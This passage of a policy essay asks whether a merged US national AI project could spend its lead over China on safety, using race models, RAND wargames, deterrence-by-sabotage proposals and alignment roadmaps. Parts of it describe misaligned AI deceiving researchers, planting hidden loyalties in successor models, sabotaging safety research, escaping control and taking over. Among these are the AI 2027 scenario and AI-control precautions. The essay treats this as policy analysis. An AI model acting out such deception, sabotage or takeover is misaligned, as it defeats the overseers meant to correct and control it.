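The first premise is therefore true of commercial rivalry, as long as the government leaves no competitor outside the merger. It is much less certain that the project could wait without being penalized by someone at home. Merging has an advantage here, because officials can postpone a government project's deadlines, while a commercial laboratory can't change its rivals' release dates. But the same officials can also bring a deadline forward, promise a new model by a certain date, or start a second laboratory if the first one disappoints them.

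Much would depend on whether the project's director could delay a training run without losing funding or their job. A director who had to show Congress progress every year would have a reason to keep training even with no American competitor. The commission that recommended a Manhattan Project-like program to Congress in 2024 also asked for multiyear contracting authority. That might ease the yearly pressure, but the commission wanted the authority so that the country could race to AGI.

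## What race models and simulated crises say about a leader's caution

A merged project that faced no penalty at home for waiting would still have a foreign rival. Race models show how cautious a leader can be while a rival is trying to catch up, and simulated crises give some idea of whether people would be that cautious.

### The leader's safety in a simple race

The best-known model comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the precipice* (2013). Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity toward rivals. At *e* =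 0 the team doesn't care who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by going below *s* − Δ. Overtaking is therefore worth about *s* − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team stays back as long as

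*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result.

In this model, a lead of 1 equals all the speed a team could gain by dropping every precaution. If complete precautions delayed an AI by a year, a six-month lead would be 0.5. At maximum enmity, the leader can stay ahead only if its precautions delay it by no more than its lead. At lower enmity it can take more precautions and still stay ahead, because a rival that also fears a disaster won't drop all its own precautions to get ahead.

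With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, which leaves a 40 percent chance of disaster. Suppose a merger raises the lead to 0.4 by pooling American chips and researchers, but also raises enmity to 0.8 by alarming the foreign rival. The leader's safety falls to 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and the chance of disaster rises to 50 percent. The merged project would need a lead of 0.48 to be as safe as the separate laboratories were.

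Every team in the paper's model has the same enmity, but only the second team's enters the calculation. Even a project run by very careful people would therefore have to cut precautions to stay ahead of a rival desperate to stop it.

This example assumes that the leader's closest competitor before the merger was foreign, but it is more likely to be another American laboratory. If that laboratory is only 0.05 behind and its enmity toward the leader is 0.2, the leader can maintain safety of only 0.25, even if competition with the foreign rival alone would allow 0.6. A merger that left the project with safety of 0.5 would double that level, despite the greater foreign enmity. In this model, merging helps most when the domestic laboratories are nearly level and the foreign rival is well behind and not much alarmed by the merger.

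### More teams and more information

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, partly because the top two are then likely to be closer together. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend encouraging groups to merge. They also list merging, along with building trust between nations, as a way to reduce enmity, but merging American laboratories would reduce the number of teams without improving relations with China.

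Their most surprising result is that information increases the danger. The table applies their formulas to a race in which enmity is 1 and each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

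When two teams don't know who is ahead, neither gains much by cutting precautions, because a small increase in speed changes its chance of winning only slightly. If they learn that they are almost level, a small increase decides the race, so both cut precautions. But when enmity is low and capability matters little, races in which everyone's capability is public can be safer than races in which each team knows only its own. Adding teams can also reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, because only weak teams cut precautions in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

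Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, notes that a country that overestimates its rival may invest too much in capability, while one that learns it is far behind may give up and so lower the risk. In the model, public information is less risky than private information unless a small advantage in performance is likely to decide the race. If officials had believed in July 2026 that Kimi K3 had erased the American lead, the simple formula would have implied taking no precautions at all.

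### When the laggard gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a longer lead can make the leader less safe, which never happens in Armstrong and colleagues' model. In its model, two countries learn about a dangerous technology over time, and in each period they choose whether to deploy it or wait until they understand it better. They can deploy the most powerful version they know how to build, or a weaker one that they understand well enough to make safer. A country that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy without risk. Both consider a disaster worse than losing.

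If the laggard is so far behind that it could hardly win even by cutting corners, it waits, and the risk is low. It also waits if it doesn't much mind losing. The risk is high when the laggard is hostile and its technology is good enough to win. Waiting would probably mean losing, so it deploys its best version before making it safe. If it had caught up, it could have deployed an equally powerful system with less risk. In these conditions, a close race is safer than one with a clear leader.

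The leader may respond by taking more risk too. If it expects the laggard to deploy something dangerous, it has a reason to win before that happens. Even officials who cared only about safety might then decide against a pause. Chinese developers, whose models are close to the frontier, look more like capable laggards than hopeless ones, although it is harder to say how hostile they would be. A merger that lengthened the American lead by a few months might make them more willing to gamble, while one that put them years behind might make them give up.

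Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology somewhat safer can increase the total risk. In one of their examples, where enmity is 0.3 and one country is ahead, the leader waits if deploying the most powerful available version carries more than about a 20 percent chance of disaster. Below about 17 percent, both countries deploy the most powerful version they have at every stage. A pause that produced modest safety improvements could persuade officials that a system was ready when it was still dangerous. The effect is weaker at high enmity, because countries are then more willing to deploy their riskiest systems anyway, and safety work makes those systems less risky.

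Economists who study patent races have found that leaders sometimes relax. In a model from the 1980s, Christopher Harris and John Vickers found that firms competing for a patent work hardest when they are close together and ease off as the gap widens. According to Stafford and colleagues, large gaps also discourage laggards in other models of innovation races. This gives some support to the idea that a project with a very long lead would slow down. But a firm that eases off is saving money on research it no longer needs to hurry, and doesn't necessarily use the time to make its invention safer.

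### Models from 2025 and 2026

Recent models differ on whether the fear of catastrophe slows a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which both players deploy AGI early, however large the catastrophe. A catastrophe would harm both players whoever caused it, so its size cancels out when a player compares going first with going second. By contrast, Root (2026) finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that when the games include existential risks that accumulate over time, conditions can arise in which the players cooperate to prevent proliferation.

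*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) helps to explain the disagreement. It responds to a proposal that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made in September 2026 to slow capability work so that safety research could catch up. In its model, two firms choose a speed at every moment, from 0 for a pause to 1 for racing at full speed. The danger depends on how far the more capable firm has gone beyond the level that safety research can handle. At intermediate levels of danger there are two stable outcomes, one in which both firms race and one in which both keep to a safer pace. Neither firm gains by slowing down alone if it expects the other to race, or by speeding up if it expects the other to hold back. Faster safety progress and more patience make the slower outcome easier to sustain, but the racing outcome remains possible even if safety research advances almost as fast as the firms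 can.

A merger would solve this problem between two American firms, because one owner would decide how fast both move. But the merged project would still have the same problem with its foreign rival.

Racing also harms safety research in a way that the simpler models leave out. Researchers use each generation of AI to help with safety work, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if developers replace their systems twice as quickly, researchers have half as long to use each one. A country that wins by racing therefore reaches every level of capability after doing less safety work. This matters a great deal if development is safe only while a developer's capability stays within the range it knows how to handle.

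### Where governments differ from the players

The largest problem with applying Armstrong and colleagues' formula to a government is that it assumes the fourth premise. In the formula, the winner's payoff is the same however it uses its lead, so the only useful thing a leader can do with a spare month is make its AI safer. A government could exploit its lead in other ways. The formula gives the most safety that a lead allows, and a leader who wanted other things from its lead would choose less.

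The models also treat each country as one player with fixed preferences. In a real project, the president, the defense secretary and the director might disagree about how dangerous a system was, and an election could replace two of them. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, more patient players can sustain a slower pace more easily, and officials with two years left in office might be less patient than a company's founder.

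In the simplest version of the race, both sides know how large the lead is, and the laggard knows how careful the leader is being. In practice, American officials would have only rough estimates of the lead. Their rivals would find it even harder to judge the precautions inside a secret project, and might assume it was taking none.

The race models are too pessimistic because they unrealistically assume that the leader makes only one choice about safety. In *Racing to the precipice*, the race ends with the first AI, so the leader can't revise that choice. A national project would train a series of AI models, so it could pause for a month, see whether its rival was gaining, and then decide whether to extend the pause. That would make caution less risky.

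### Simulated crises

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop exercise in which participants play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu as they develop increasingly powerful AI. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of people who facilitated 43 of these games over four years. Races between teams were destabilizing. Players repeatedly reached international agreements but had trouble making them robust, and unexpected crises could change a game dramatically. Cybersecurity was also critical, which fits the earlier point that theft can end a lead. These findings are facilitators' observations and don't include the proportion of leaders who chose to slow down.

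RAND has run many more exercises. Participants usually play members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president. Each session takes two hours and needs no preparation. An expert briefs the players on a crisis, they discuss what to recommend, and then the situation changes and they discuss it again. By October 2025, according to Rich Girven, RAND had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has since put the number of simulations in the hundreds.

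The most relevant scenario is Two Moonshots, which Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe in *Infinite Potential* after six runs. Players first learned that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had passed a threshold it considered AGI and asked the government for support.

Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended accelerating American progress or obstructing China's. Those who emphasized safety were willing to give up some advantage to reach an understanding with China. Players who thought AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, fast enough that the government would have to bypass its normal procedures. Many also proposed helping the laboratories by investing capital, relaxing energy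 rules or giving them access to sensitive data.

This is some of the best evidence on the fourth premise, and it is mixed. At least some players would have spent part of a lead on safety, but their choices depended on what they believed about AGI. Predd and colleagues say that players had to judge technical claims about the Chinese program and the American company before deciding how to respond. The same information could lead one group to slow down and another to speed up.

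In Robot Insurgency, which Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe in another *Infinite Potential* report, players responded to a cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. At first they didn't know who was responsible. If China had done it, they wanted to respond assertively to deter or preempt Chinese action elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If an AI system had escaped control, they wanted to work with China to stop it from spreading. They recognized that they couldn't do both. Uncertainty about further attacks made them favor more aggressive action.

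A national project might face the same difficulty if one of its models behaved strangely during a pause. The cause could be misalignment, which would justify a longer pause, or foreign sabotage, which might persuade officials to end it.

### AI 2027 and its two endings

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published the scenario AI 2027 in April 2025. In the scenario, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, leads the race, with a Chinese developer about two months behind. OpenBrain's researchers find signs that its most capable model, Agent-4, is misaligned, and a committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to stop using it.

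In the first ending, the committee keeps going because it fears losing to China. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4 rather than to OpenBrain. The successor wins the government's trust, makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart, and in 2030 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the second ending, the committee slows down and brings in outside researchers, who confirm that Agent-4 has been deceiving them. OpenBrain shuts it down and builds more transparent systems. The president forces other American companies to hand over most of their computing power to OpenBrain, so the company can slow down and stay ahead. Humanity survives, but a small group ends up with enormous power.

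All four premises more or less hold in the second ending, so they can fit together in a consistent story. This isn't evidence that they would hold in reality, because the authors decided what the committee would do, whether the researchers would succeed and how China would respond. They wrote the disastrous ending first, then added the second to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. They didn't use a method that would give the probability of either ending.

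Small changes in a scenario's setup can greatly affect the outcome. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors, each only one month behind, because several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026. There, a company that paused alone for two months would fall to third place.

About 25 tabletop exercises informed AI 2027. They provide somewhat better evidence than the scenario itself because the players could surprise the organizers, but the organizers still wrote the starting conditions and judged the result of each move. Starting conditions can settle in advance whether a leader is cautious. In one version of the exercise, an American executive who is much more worried about AI, and much more competent, than the organizers expect a real one to be leads an international agreement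 to pause. That version can test how a pause might work, but it can't show whether a president would want one. The organizers also have views of their own, and in July 2026 they proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported.

### How far players resemble officials

Smith and colleagues report that 17 of the 50 players in the four runs of Robot Insurgency were current or former government officials, including seven who had been senior decision-makers. The rest were analysts from RAND and other organizations. Officials filled all 11 places in the fourth run but only one of 12 in the third. RAND looked partly for people who had worked on AI policy or shown an interest in it, so the players may take AI's dangers more seriously than a typical cabinet would.

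Larger samples help only if they include the right people. RAND's Viral Uplift exercise, about a biological threat, had 119 participants across ten runs, according to Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026). A sample that size can show which arguments keep coming up, but the participants all still know the crisis is imaginary.

A real official who recommended a pause might have to defend it for months to colleagues, members of Congress and reporters, and might lose their job if the rival caught up. Players face none of this, which could make them more willing to pause. They also don't have to live with the results of an AI disaster, though, so they could instead be more willing to race, and nobody knows which effect is stronger. RAND's players had only two hours, which is more realistic for responding to a cyberattack than for a decision that officials would have to reconsider every week. They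 were also advising a president who wasn't in the room, while real advisers might hesitate to recommend a slowdown in front of a president who was set on beating China.

RAND describes the aim of its exercises as "not prediction but preparedness", and they are more useful for preparedness. They can reveal that officials lack a way to check a company's claim to have built AGI, and that finding doesn't depend on who is playing.

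The exercises with players closest to real officials took place in Europe. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior government officials playing cabinet members. But none of those three governments has a lead over the United States or China, so their officials have never had to decide whether to give one up.

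## How foreign rivals would respond to a merged American project

Estimates of the American lead are based on Chinese developers competing with several American companies. If the US government merged those companies, Chinese leaders would face a single state project and might change their plans. They could speed up or merge their own developers, steal the project's work, sabotage it, negotiate, or do several of these at once. The second premise holds only if the lead survives their response.

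### Speeding up and stealing

Chinese leaders would probably take a merger as proof that American officials thought AGI was worth taking over some of the country's most valuable companies. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) expect a US national project to alarm other countries and think it could push China into an arms race. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors an international halt to frontier AI. They cite the Manhattan Project, which the United States started partly because it feared that Nazi Germany would build an atomic bomb first. American officials had overestimated the German program, so even a largely imaginary threat can set off a crash program. Chinese leaders would be reacting to a project that existed and whose budget they could read about.

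A Chinese merger would pool chips that several laboratories now use to train similar models. Because American export controls limit how many advanced chips they can buy, pooling might help these laboratories more than it would help American ones. If it raised the Chinese rate of progress by half, a six-month American lead would shrink to four months even before the American project paused. Germany responded similarly to the Dreadnought, building battleships of the same type. But merging could also slow Chinese developers down. They publish many of their best models and can build on each other's work, which a secret state project would have to give up.

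A rival could also steal technology it couldn't build itself. A merged project would have fewer sites to guard and more money to guard them with, but Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, doubt that it could keep its secrets from a determined state. Soviet spies got information out of the Manhattan Project. Stricter measures, such as cutting computers off from the internet and watching employees closely, might drive away the best researchers. Effective security would also create another danger, because a rival that couldn't keep up by stealing the leader's work might decide to attack.

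### Why a rival might attack

Katzke and Futerman start from two assumptions that they find in the case for racing. The first is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons. The second is that governments know this and put their own survival first. China is fairly safe from a major attack today because it could retaliate with nuclear weapons. It would lose that protection permanently if an American superintelligence made retaliation impossible. Its leaders would therefore have a strong reason to stop the project before it succeeded, because they couldn't do so afterward.

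Foreign rivals might hack the project, or strike its data centers and chip factories with conventional or even small nuclear weapons. They would be gambling that the United States would keep the war limited because it also wants to survive. Katzke and Futerman note that in Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise about AI races, teams that had fallen behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

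They argue that the United States could build superintelligence without a serious risk of war only under one of three conditions. The first is that its rivals don't understand what superintelligence could do, but then they wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have no need to race either. The second is that the United States hides its progress, which would be difficult for a project that needs such large data centers and so much electricity. The third is that China thinks it has a good chance of winning, but then the race would be so close that nobody would have time for safety. This last condition is a problem for any plan to spend a lead on safety, because a rival might tolerate the project only while it had hardly any lead.

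Chinese leaders would have reason to fear a merged American project even if its supporters only wanted to stop American companies from racing each other and didn't believe it would bring a decisive advantage. They would act on their own beliefs about the project, and Aschenbrenner has suggested that superintelligence could wipe out an adversary's nuclear forces.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less sure that a rival would attack. Politicians are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a large program, and bombing a nuclear power's data centers could start a nuclear war over something that looked harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might take that risk again, especially if a rival's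 AI was clearly going through an intelligence explosion.

Aschenbrenner proposes a delay of about six months for safety research. During the delay, the project would be close enough to superintelligence to frighten its rival but would not yet have the weapons that might protect it. If the rival could see the pause and believed it was real, an attack would seem less urgent. If the pause was secret, the rival would have six more months in which to attack while the project worked on safety.

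### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang propose a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. Each country watches its rivals' AI projects and threatens to disable any that tries to achieve dominance. A saboteur might start by secretly corrupting a training run, then attack data centers if that failed. They think that if every government expected this, the threat could keep them all from rushing to build superintelligence.

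Under mutual sabotage, a national project would get time for safety whether or not its leaders wanted it, because foreign governments would be enforcing the slow pace. The fourth premise would therefore matter much less. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of losing control of AI as medium under mutual sabotage and high under a US national project, but they rate the risk of war as high under both.

They also point out that the system requires projects to be secure enough to keep dangerous models from terrorists, but insecure enough for foreign governments to see inside and sabotage them. A merged project with military-grade security might be too well protected for this. Rivals would have trouble disrupting it quietly, and their remaining options would be violent attacks.

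Governments would also need to agree on what they were forbidding. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, and from outside an ordinary training run may look much like the start of an intelligence explosion. A government might therefore strike too early out of fear or too late out of hope. Sabotage would also have to remain possible. Training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips, so projects are fairly easy to find and damage, but Barnett and Scher warn that this could change.

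A government that threatens to sabotage a rival's AI program might not be willing to do it, even if it could. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China or the United States would go to war over a nuclear-armed rival's AI program, citing Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's 2025 article *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. A merger would gather the American targets together, so a single attack could do more damage. But an attack on a government site would be more clearly an act of war than an attack on a private company, so a rival might hesitate longer before trying it.

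### Negotiating

Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries should agree not to build superintelligence. They call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. They illustrate it with the payoffs below, which list the American payoff first in each pair.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
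| **United States races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose American officials think there is a probability *p* that China will hold back. Holding back is worth 10*p* to them, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is better whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11 percent. With these payoffs, an agreement could be worth keeping even if inspectors missed many violations.

This result depends heavily on the value of 2 assigned to racing while the other side holds back. Katzke and Futerman think this value is low because even the winner might provoke a war, lose control of its AI or lose its democracy to the few people who controlled the system. If the value were 8, American officials would need to be 33 percent confident that China would hold back, and if it were 9.5, they would need to be 67 percent confident. Above 10, they would race whatever China did. A government with a long lead and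 great faith in its researchers would set the value high. A long lead could therefore make an agreement less attractive to the leader, even though it also gives the leader time to pause.

A merger could make an agreement easier to carry out. An American president could more easily promise that a government project will pause than that several private companies will. Barnett and Scher, who oppose a national project, accept that slowing down might be simpler with fewer developers to coordinate. They suggest that if the project later decided its strategy was too dangerous, it could switch to designing the technology needed to enforce a halt. Foreign inspectors would also have fewer developers to watch.

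The project might not let inspectors in. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman found that arms control is rare mainly because monitoring thorough enough to catch cheating tends to expose other military secrets. Katzke and Futerman, who draw on this work, think superintelligence might be an exception, because a project to build it would need enormous data centers that satellites can see, and no country's economy would yet depend on a system nobody had built. Their argument fits a dedicated government site better than it fits today's companies, which sell the same models they are trying to make superhuman. But a site that also did intelligence work would have many more secrets, which would give its managers a good reason to turn inspectors away.

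A long enough lead might also discourage a rival from competing at all, as it does in Stafford and colleagues' race model. Barnett and Scher think that centralizing American development could extend the lead. Aschenbrenner expects that a strong enough lead would let the United States negotiate an international safety regime on its own terms. Rendall and colleagues reply that this could be difficult. China would have to let the United States finish building superintelligence without attacking, and then either give in or be disarmed with losses that Americans would accept. A lead of about six months is probably too short to make Chinese leaders give up, though it may be long enough to worry them.

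### A project meant to beat China

The government would need a strong public reason to take over or close private companies, and competition with China is an obvious one. Hadshar and Davidson argue that a project justified this way would be harder to pause. Congress would have paid for a lead, so a director who let the lead shrink would seem to be failing. Every report of a new Chinese model would become an argument for ending the pause. Officials who had called a Chinese victory a disaster would have to justify a pause that made one more likely.

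American politicians were already arguing this way in September 2026, after Amodei proposed slowing down. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the country couldn't have a moratorium without losing its edge to China, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it was important to stay ahead, according to Reuters reports cited in Qi's *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026). Neither man had a government project to defend or had promised voters that one would win.

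The Chinese reaction to Amodei's AI slowdown plan suggests how a rival might see an American pause. In his essay, he also asked the US government not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. China's commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to slow China down and widen the American lead. In Qi's article, Chinese experts said that Americans who wanted to slow down and those who refused both aimed to contain China.

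These comments appeared in Global Times, a state-run newspaper, and may simply repeat the official line. But Xiang raises a real difficulty. A project that pauses while its government holds the rival back is trying to spend its lead on safety without letting the rival draw closer. This may be sensible, because it makes the lead last longer, but it also makes it harder to convince the rival that the pause is for safety.

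### Whether China is racing

Rendall and colleagues think China is not yet racing at full speed. If they are right, a merger could still provoke it to speed up. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they find that China, at least in public, neither talks nor acts as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says the story that China is racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance comes almost entirely from Americans. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have an interest in exaggerating the threat. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that the US government has been racing consistently, since it has allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

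Chinese officials' statements generally fit this view. The government's AI Plus plan of August 2025 concentrates on spreading AI through industry and public services. When Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026, he told President Trump that the two powers were responsible for keeping AI under human control (Moneycontrol Hindi, *‘AI इंसानों के कंट्रोल में रहे’*, 2026). The two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, though experts had seen no breakthrough (The News International, *US, China agree on AI ‘communication channel’ after Trump-Xi summit*, 2026). Within a month, China's commerce ministry protested against American sanctions on Chinese AI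 companies (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026).

Such statements are easy to make, and a government secretly racing would have good reason to make them. Chinese companies are more openly ambitious. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that the company's goal is AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a step toward superintelligence.

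The export controls that China proposed on October 16, 2026, list 23 AI technologies and show more concretely what its laboratories have built. A company would need permission to transfer a large model's core technology abroad if the model met any of several conditions, including at least 10²⁶ training operations, at least two trillion parameters, and a place in the world's top ten. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), an article in the magazine South Reviews, names three Chinese models above the parameter threshold: Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. DeepSeek V4 Pro has only 1.6 trillion parameters but ranks in the top ten. The draft would also restrict technology for agents that can break a job into at least 20 steps, or for running at least 60 agents together, if they meet set standards of accuracy.

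China would ban exports of some other systems outright. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the banned exports include the core technologies of models trained on the country's most sensitive data, and of agents that serve national defense, critical information infrastructure and core government work.

China's export controls would have large exceptions. They would not cover technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers, so they would apply to the closed ERNIE 5.0 but not to the open versions of Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Foreigners could also keep using restricted models through apps and APIs. According to a state news agency report by 谢 and 黄 (2026), *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a commerce ministry spokesperson said that most AI technology would remain free to export and that China wanted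 to work with other countries on the risk of losing control of AI.

The draft is weak evidence of a race to superintelligence, because a government that regarded its best models as decisive weapons would be unlikely to let companies publish them. But it does weaken Rendall and colleagues' point about the absence of technology controls. 荣 connects the draft with Manus, a company that developed an AI agent in China and moved to Singapore in 2025. Manus agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion, but the Chinese government blocked the sale in April 2026. If an American merger alarmed the same officials, they could drop the exception for open-source models and would probably be able to merge China's own laboratories.

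A merged American project could lose its lead to Chinese companies, which came within months of the American frontier without a national project and while competing with one another for scarce chips. The merger might prompt the Chinese government to give these companies its full support, and they could then move faster than they did in 2026.

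## What safety work extra time could buy

Even if China sped up in response to a merger, the project might still have a lead of some months. The third premise is that its researchers could use that time to make AI safer. How much they could do would depend on how and when the project slowed down.

### Ways to slow down

The project could delay its next training run while researchers study the model they already have. It could also keep training but move chips and staff from capability work to alignment. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, director of the AI Futures Project, made a similar proposal to a Senate subcommittee in September 2026. Kokotajlo cited estimates that the leading laboratories use about half their computing power for AI research and development. He suggested cutting that to around 10 percent, which would free chips for safety research and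 useful products.

Stopping for four months and working at half speed for eight would each shorten the project's lead by four months, if the rival kept up the project's normal pace. Half speed would give people twice as long to think and to check each other's work. But the models would keep getting more capable, so a test result from the second month might no longer hold in the seventh, whereas during a full stop the models would stay the same while researchers studied them.

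Longer testing helps only if the project restricts the model's use in the meantime, especially inside the laboratory. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project have drafted a roadmap for a cautious developer, summarized in *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*. They worry most that a misaligned AI would plant hidden loyalties in the models it helped to build, and next that it would sabotage safety research. An AI could do both without being released to customers. According to Hamamoto, the AI Futures Project suggested in August 2026 that developers automate AI research only with models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. This would give researchers at least nine months to find a model's faults before it could affect its successors.

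The project could also get more done each month by having AI systems do much of the safety research. They could run experiments, look for weaknesses in the monitoring, and build deliberately flawed models to practice on. Because these AIs might be scheming, Greenblatt and Larsen rely on what researchers call control, meaning precautions (such as monitoring by other AIs) that should prevent a catastrophe even if the AI doing the work is misaligned.

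### When to stop

Greenblatt and Larsen would normally keep making AI systems more capable until the systems could take over both AI research and safety research. They would then stop increasing the systems' general capabilities and spend most of the lead on making them trustworthy. The pause would end when they handed control to the AIs, which would then build their own successors and make the strategic decisions.

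Their main reason for waiting is that better AIs would do more safety work per month. Greenblatt expects safety research to speed up less than AI research in general, because its results are harder to check. In one estimate he raises the general speedup to the power of 0.6:

3^0.6 ≈ 1.9

15^0.6 ≈ 5.1

A one-month pause would yield about 1.9 months of safety work at the old pace if AI had tripled the speed of research labor, and 5.1 months if AI had made that labor 15 times as fast. A project that paused when labor was three times as fast would need more than ten months to do the safety work it could do in four months when labor was 15 times as fast.

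Waiting to use the lead until models are more capable also lets researchers study the kind of system they are worried about. A weak model may have no tendency to deceive anyone, so finding nothing wrong with it is little evidence that its successors will be safe. A project that paused too early could use up its lead and then have to rush through the dangerous stage.

Other writers want the extra time at about the same point. Aschenbrenner puts his six-month delay in the middle of the intelligence explosion. Marsh's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* describes a plan in which the US government builds the most capable AGI that people can control, then spends a lead of a year or more on automated alignment research. A commenter on *The Checklist*, a forum post about AI safety, wants more than three years between the first AIs that people could trust to take over and when competition forces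 anyone to build substantially superhuman ones.

Greenblatt and Larsen would slow down earlier if control stopped working on weaker systems, because waiting would be too dangerous, or if the project's lead were so long that it could pause twice. Bad security is a less obvious reason to slow down early. If most Chinese progress came from leaked American models and methods, a slower American project would leak less, so slowing down would barely shrink its lead.

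A project that plans to stop late has to recognize the right moment to stop. In the AI Futures Project's scenario AI 2040, an unrestrained race goes from automated coding in early 2030 to a superhuman AI researcher by mid-2030 and superintelligence in early 2031. At that pace, a project that recognized the right moment three months late would have gone far past it. Greenblatt and Larsen expect companies to recognize the moment too late, and they don't know exactly where it is themselves. Larsen's 80 percent range for how much AI would be speeding up research by then is 5 to 100 times. Some skeptics reject the whole approach because they think an AI able to do the hard parts of safety research would already be too dangerous to trust.

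### Greenblatt's plans and risk estimates

AI 2040, which Greenblatt wrote with five co-authors, compares several plans that differ in how much governments and companies are willing to do. Eli Lifland, another co-author, estimated how much time would pass under each plan between automated coding and an AI capable of taking over, and how likely each plan would be to prevent a takeover. Hamamoto reports Lifland's median estimates.

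| Plan | Who slows down | Time between the two milestones | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Almost nobody, though developers spend at least 1% of their resources on safety | About 1 year | 25% |
| C | The leading laboratory, by at least a month | About 1.1 years | 40% |
| C+ | American laboratories, by at least two months, under domestic regulation | About 1.5 years | 45% |
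| B | The United States, while it sabotages Chinese AI projects | 2 to 3 years | 50% |
| A | The United States and China, under a verified agreement | About 6 years | 72% |

In AI 2040, Plan B includes a national project that merges the major laboratories under the president's ultimate control. A merged project that didn't use sabotage would be closer to Plan C or C+. Greenblatt and Larsen wrote their roadmap for Plan C, with a lead of one to 12 months. They say it would also suit a government that wanted to reduce the risk as much as possible without sabotaging China or losing to it.

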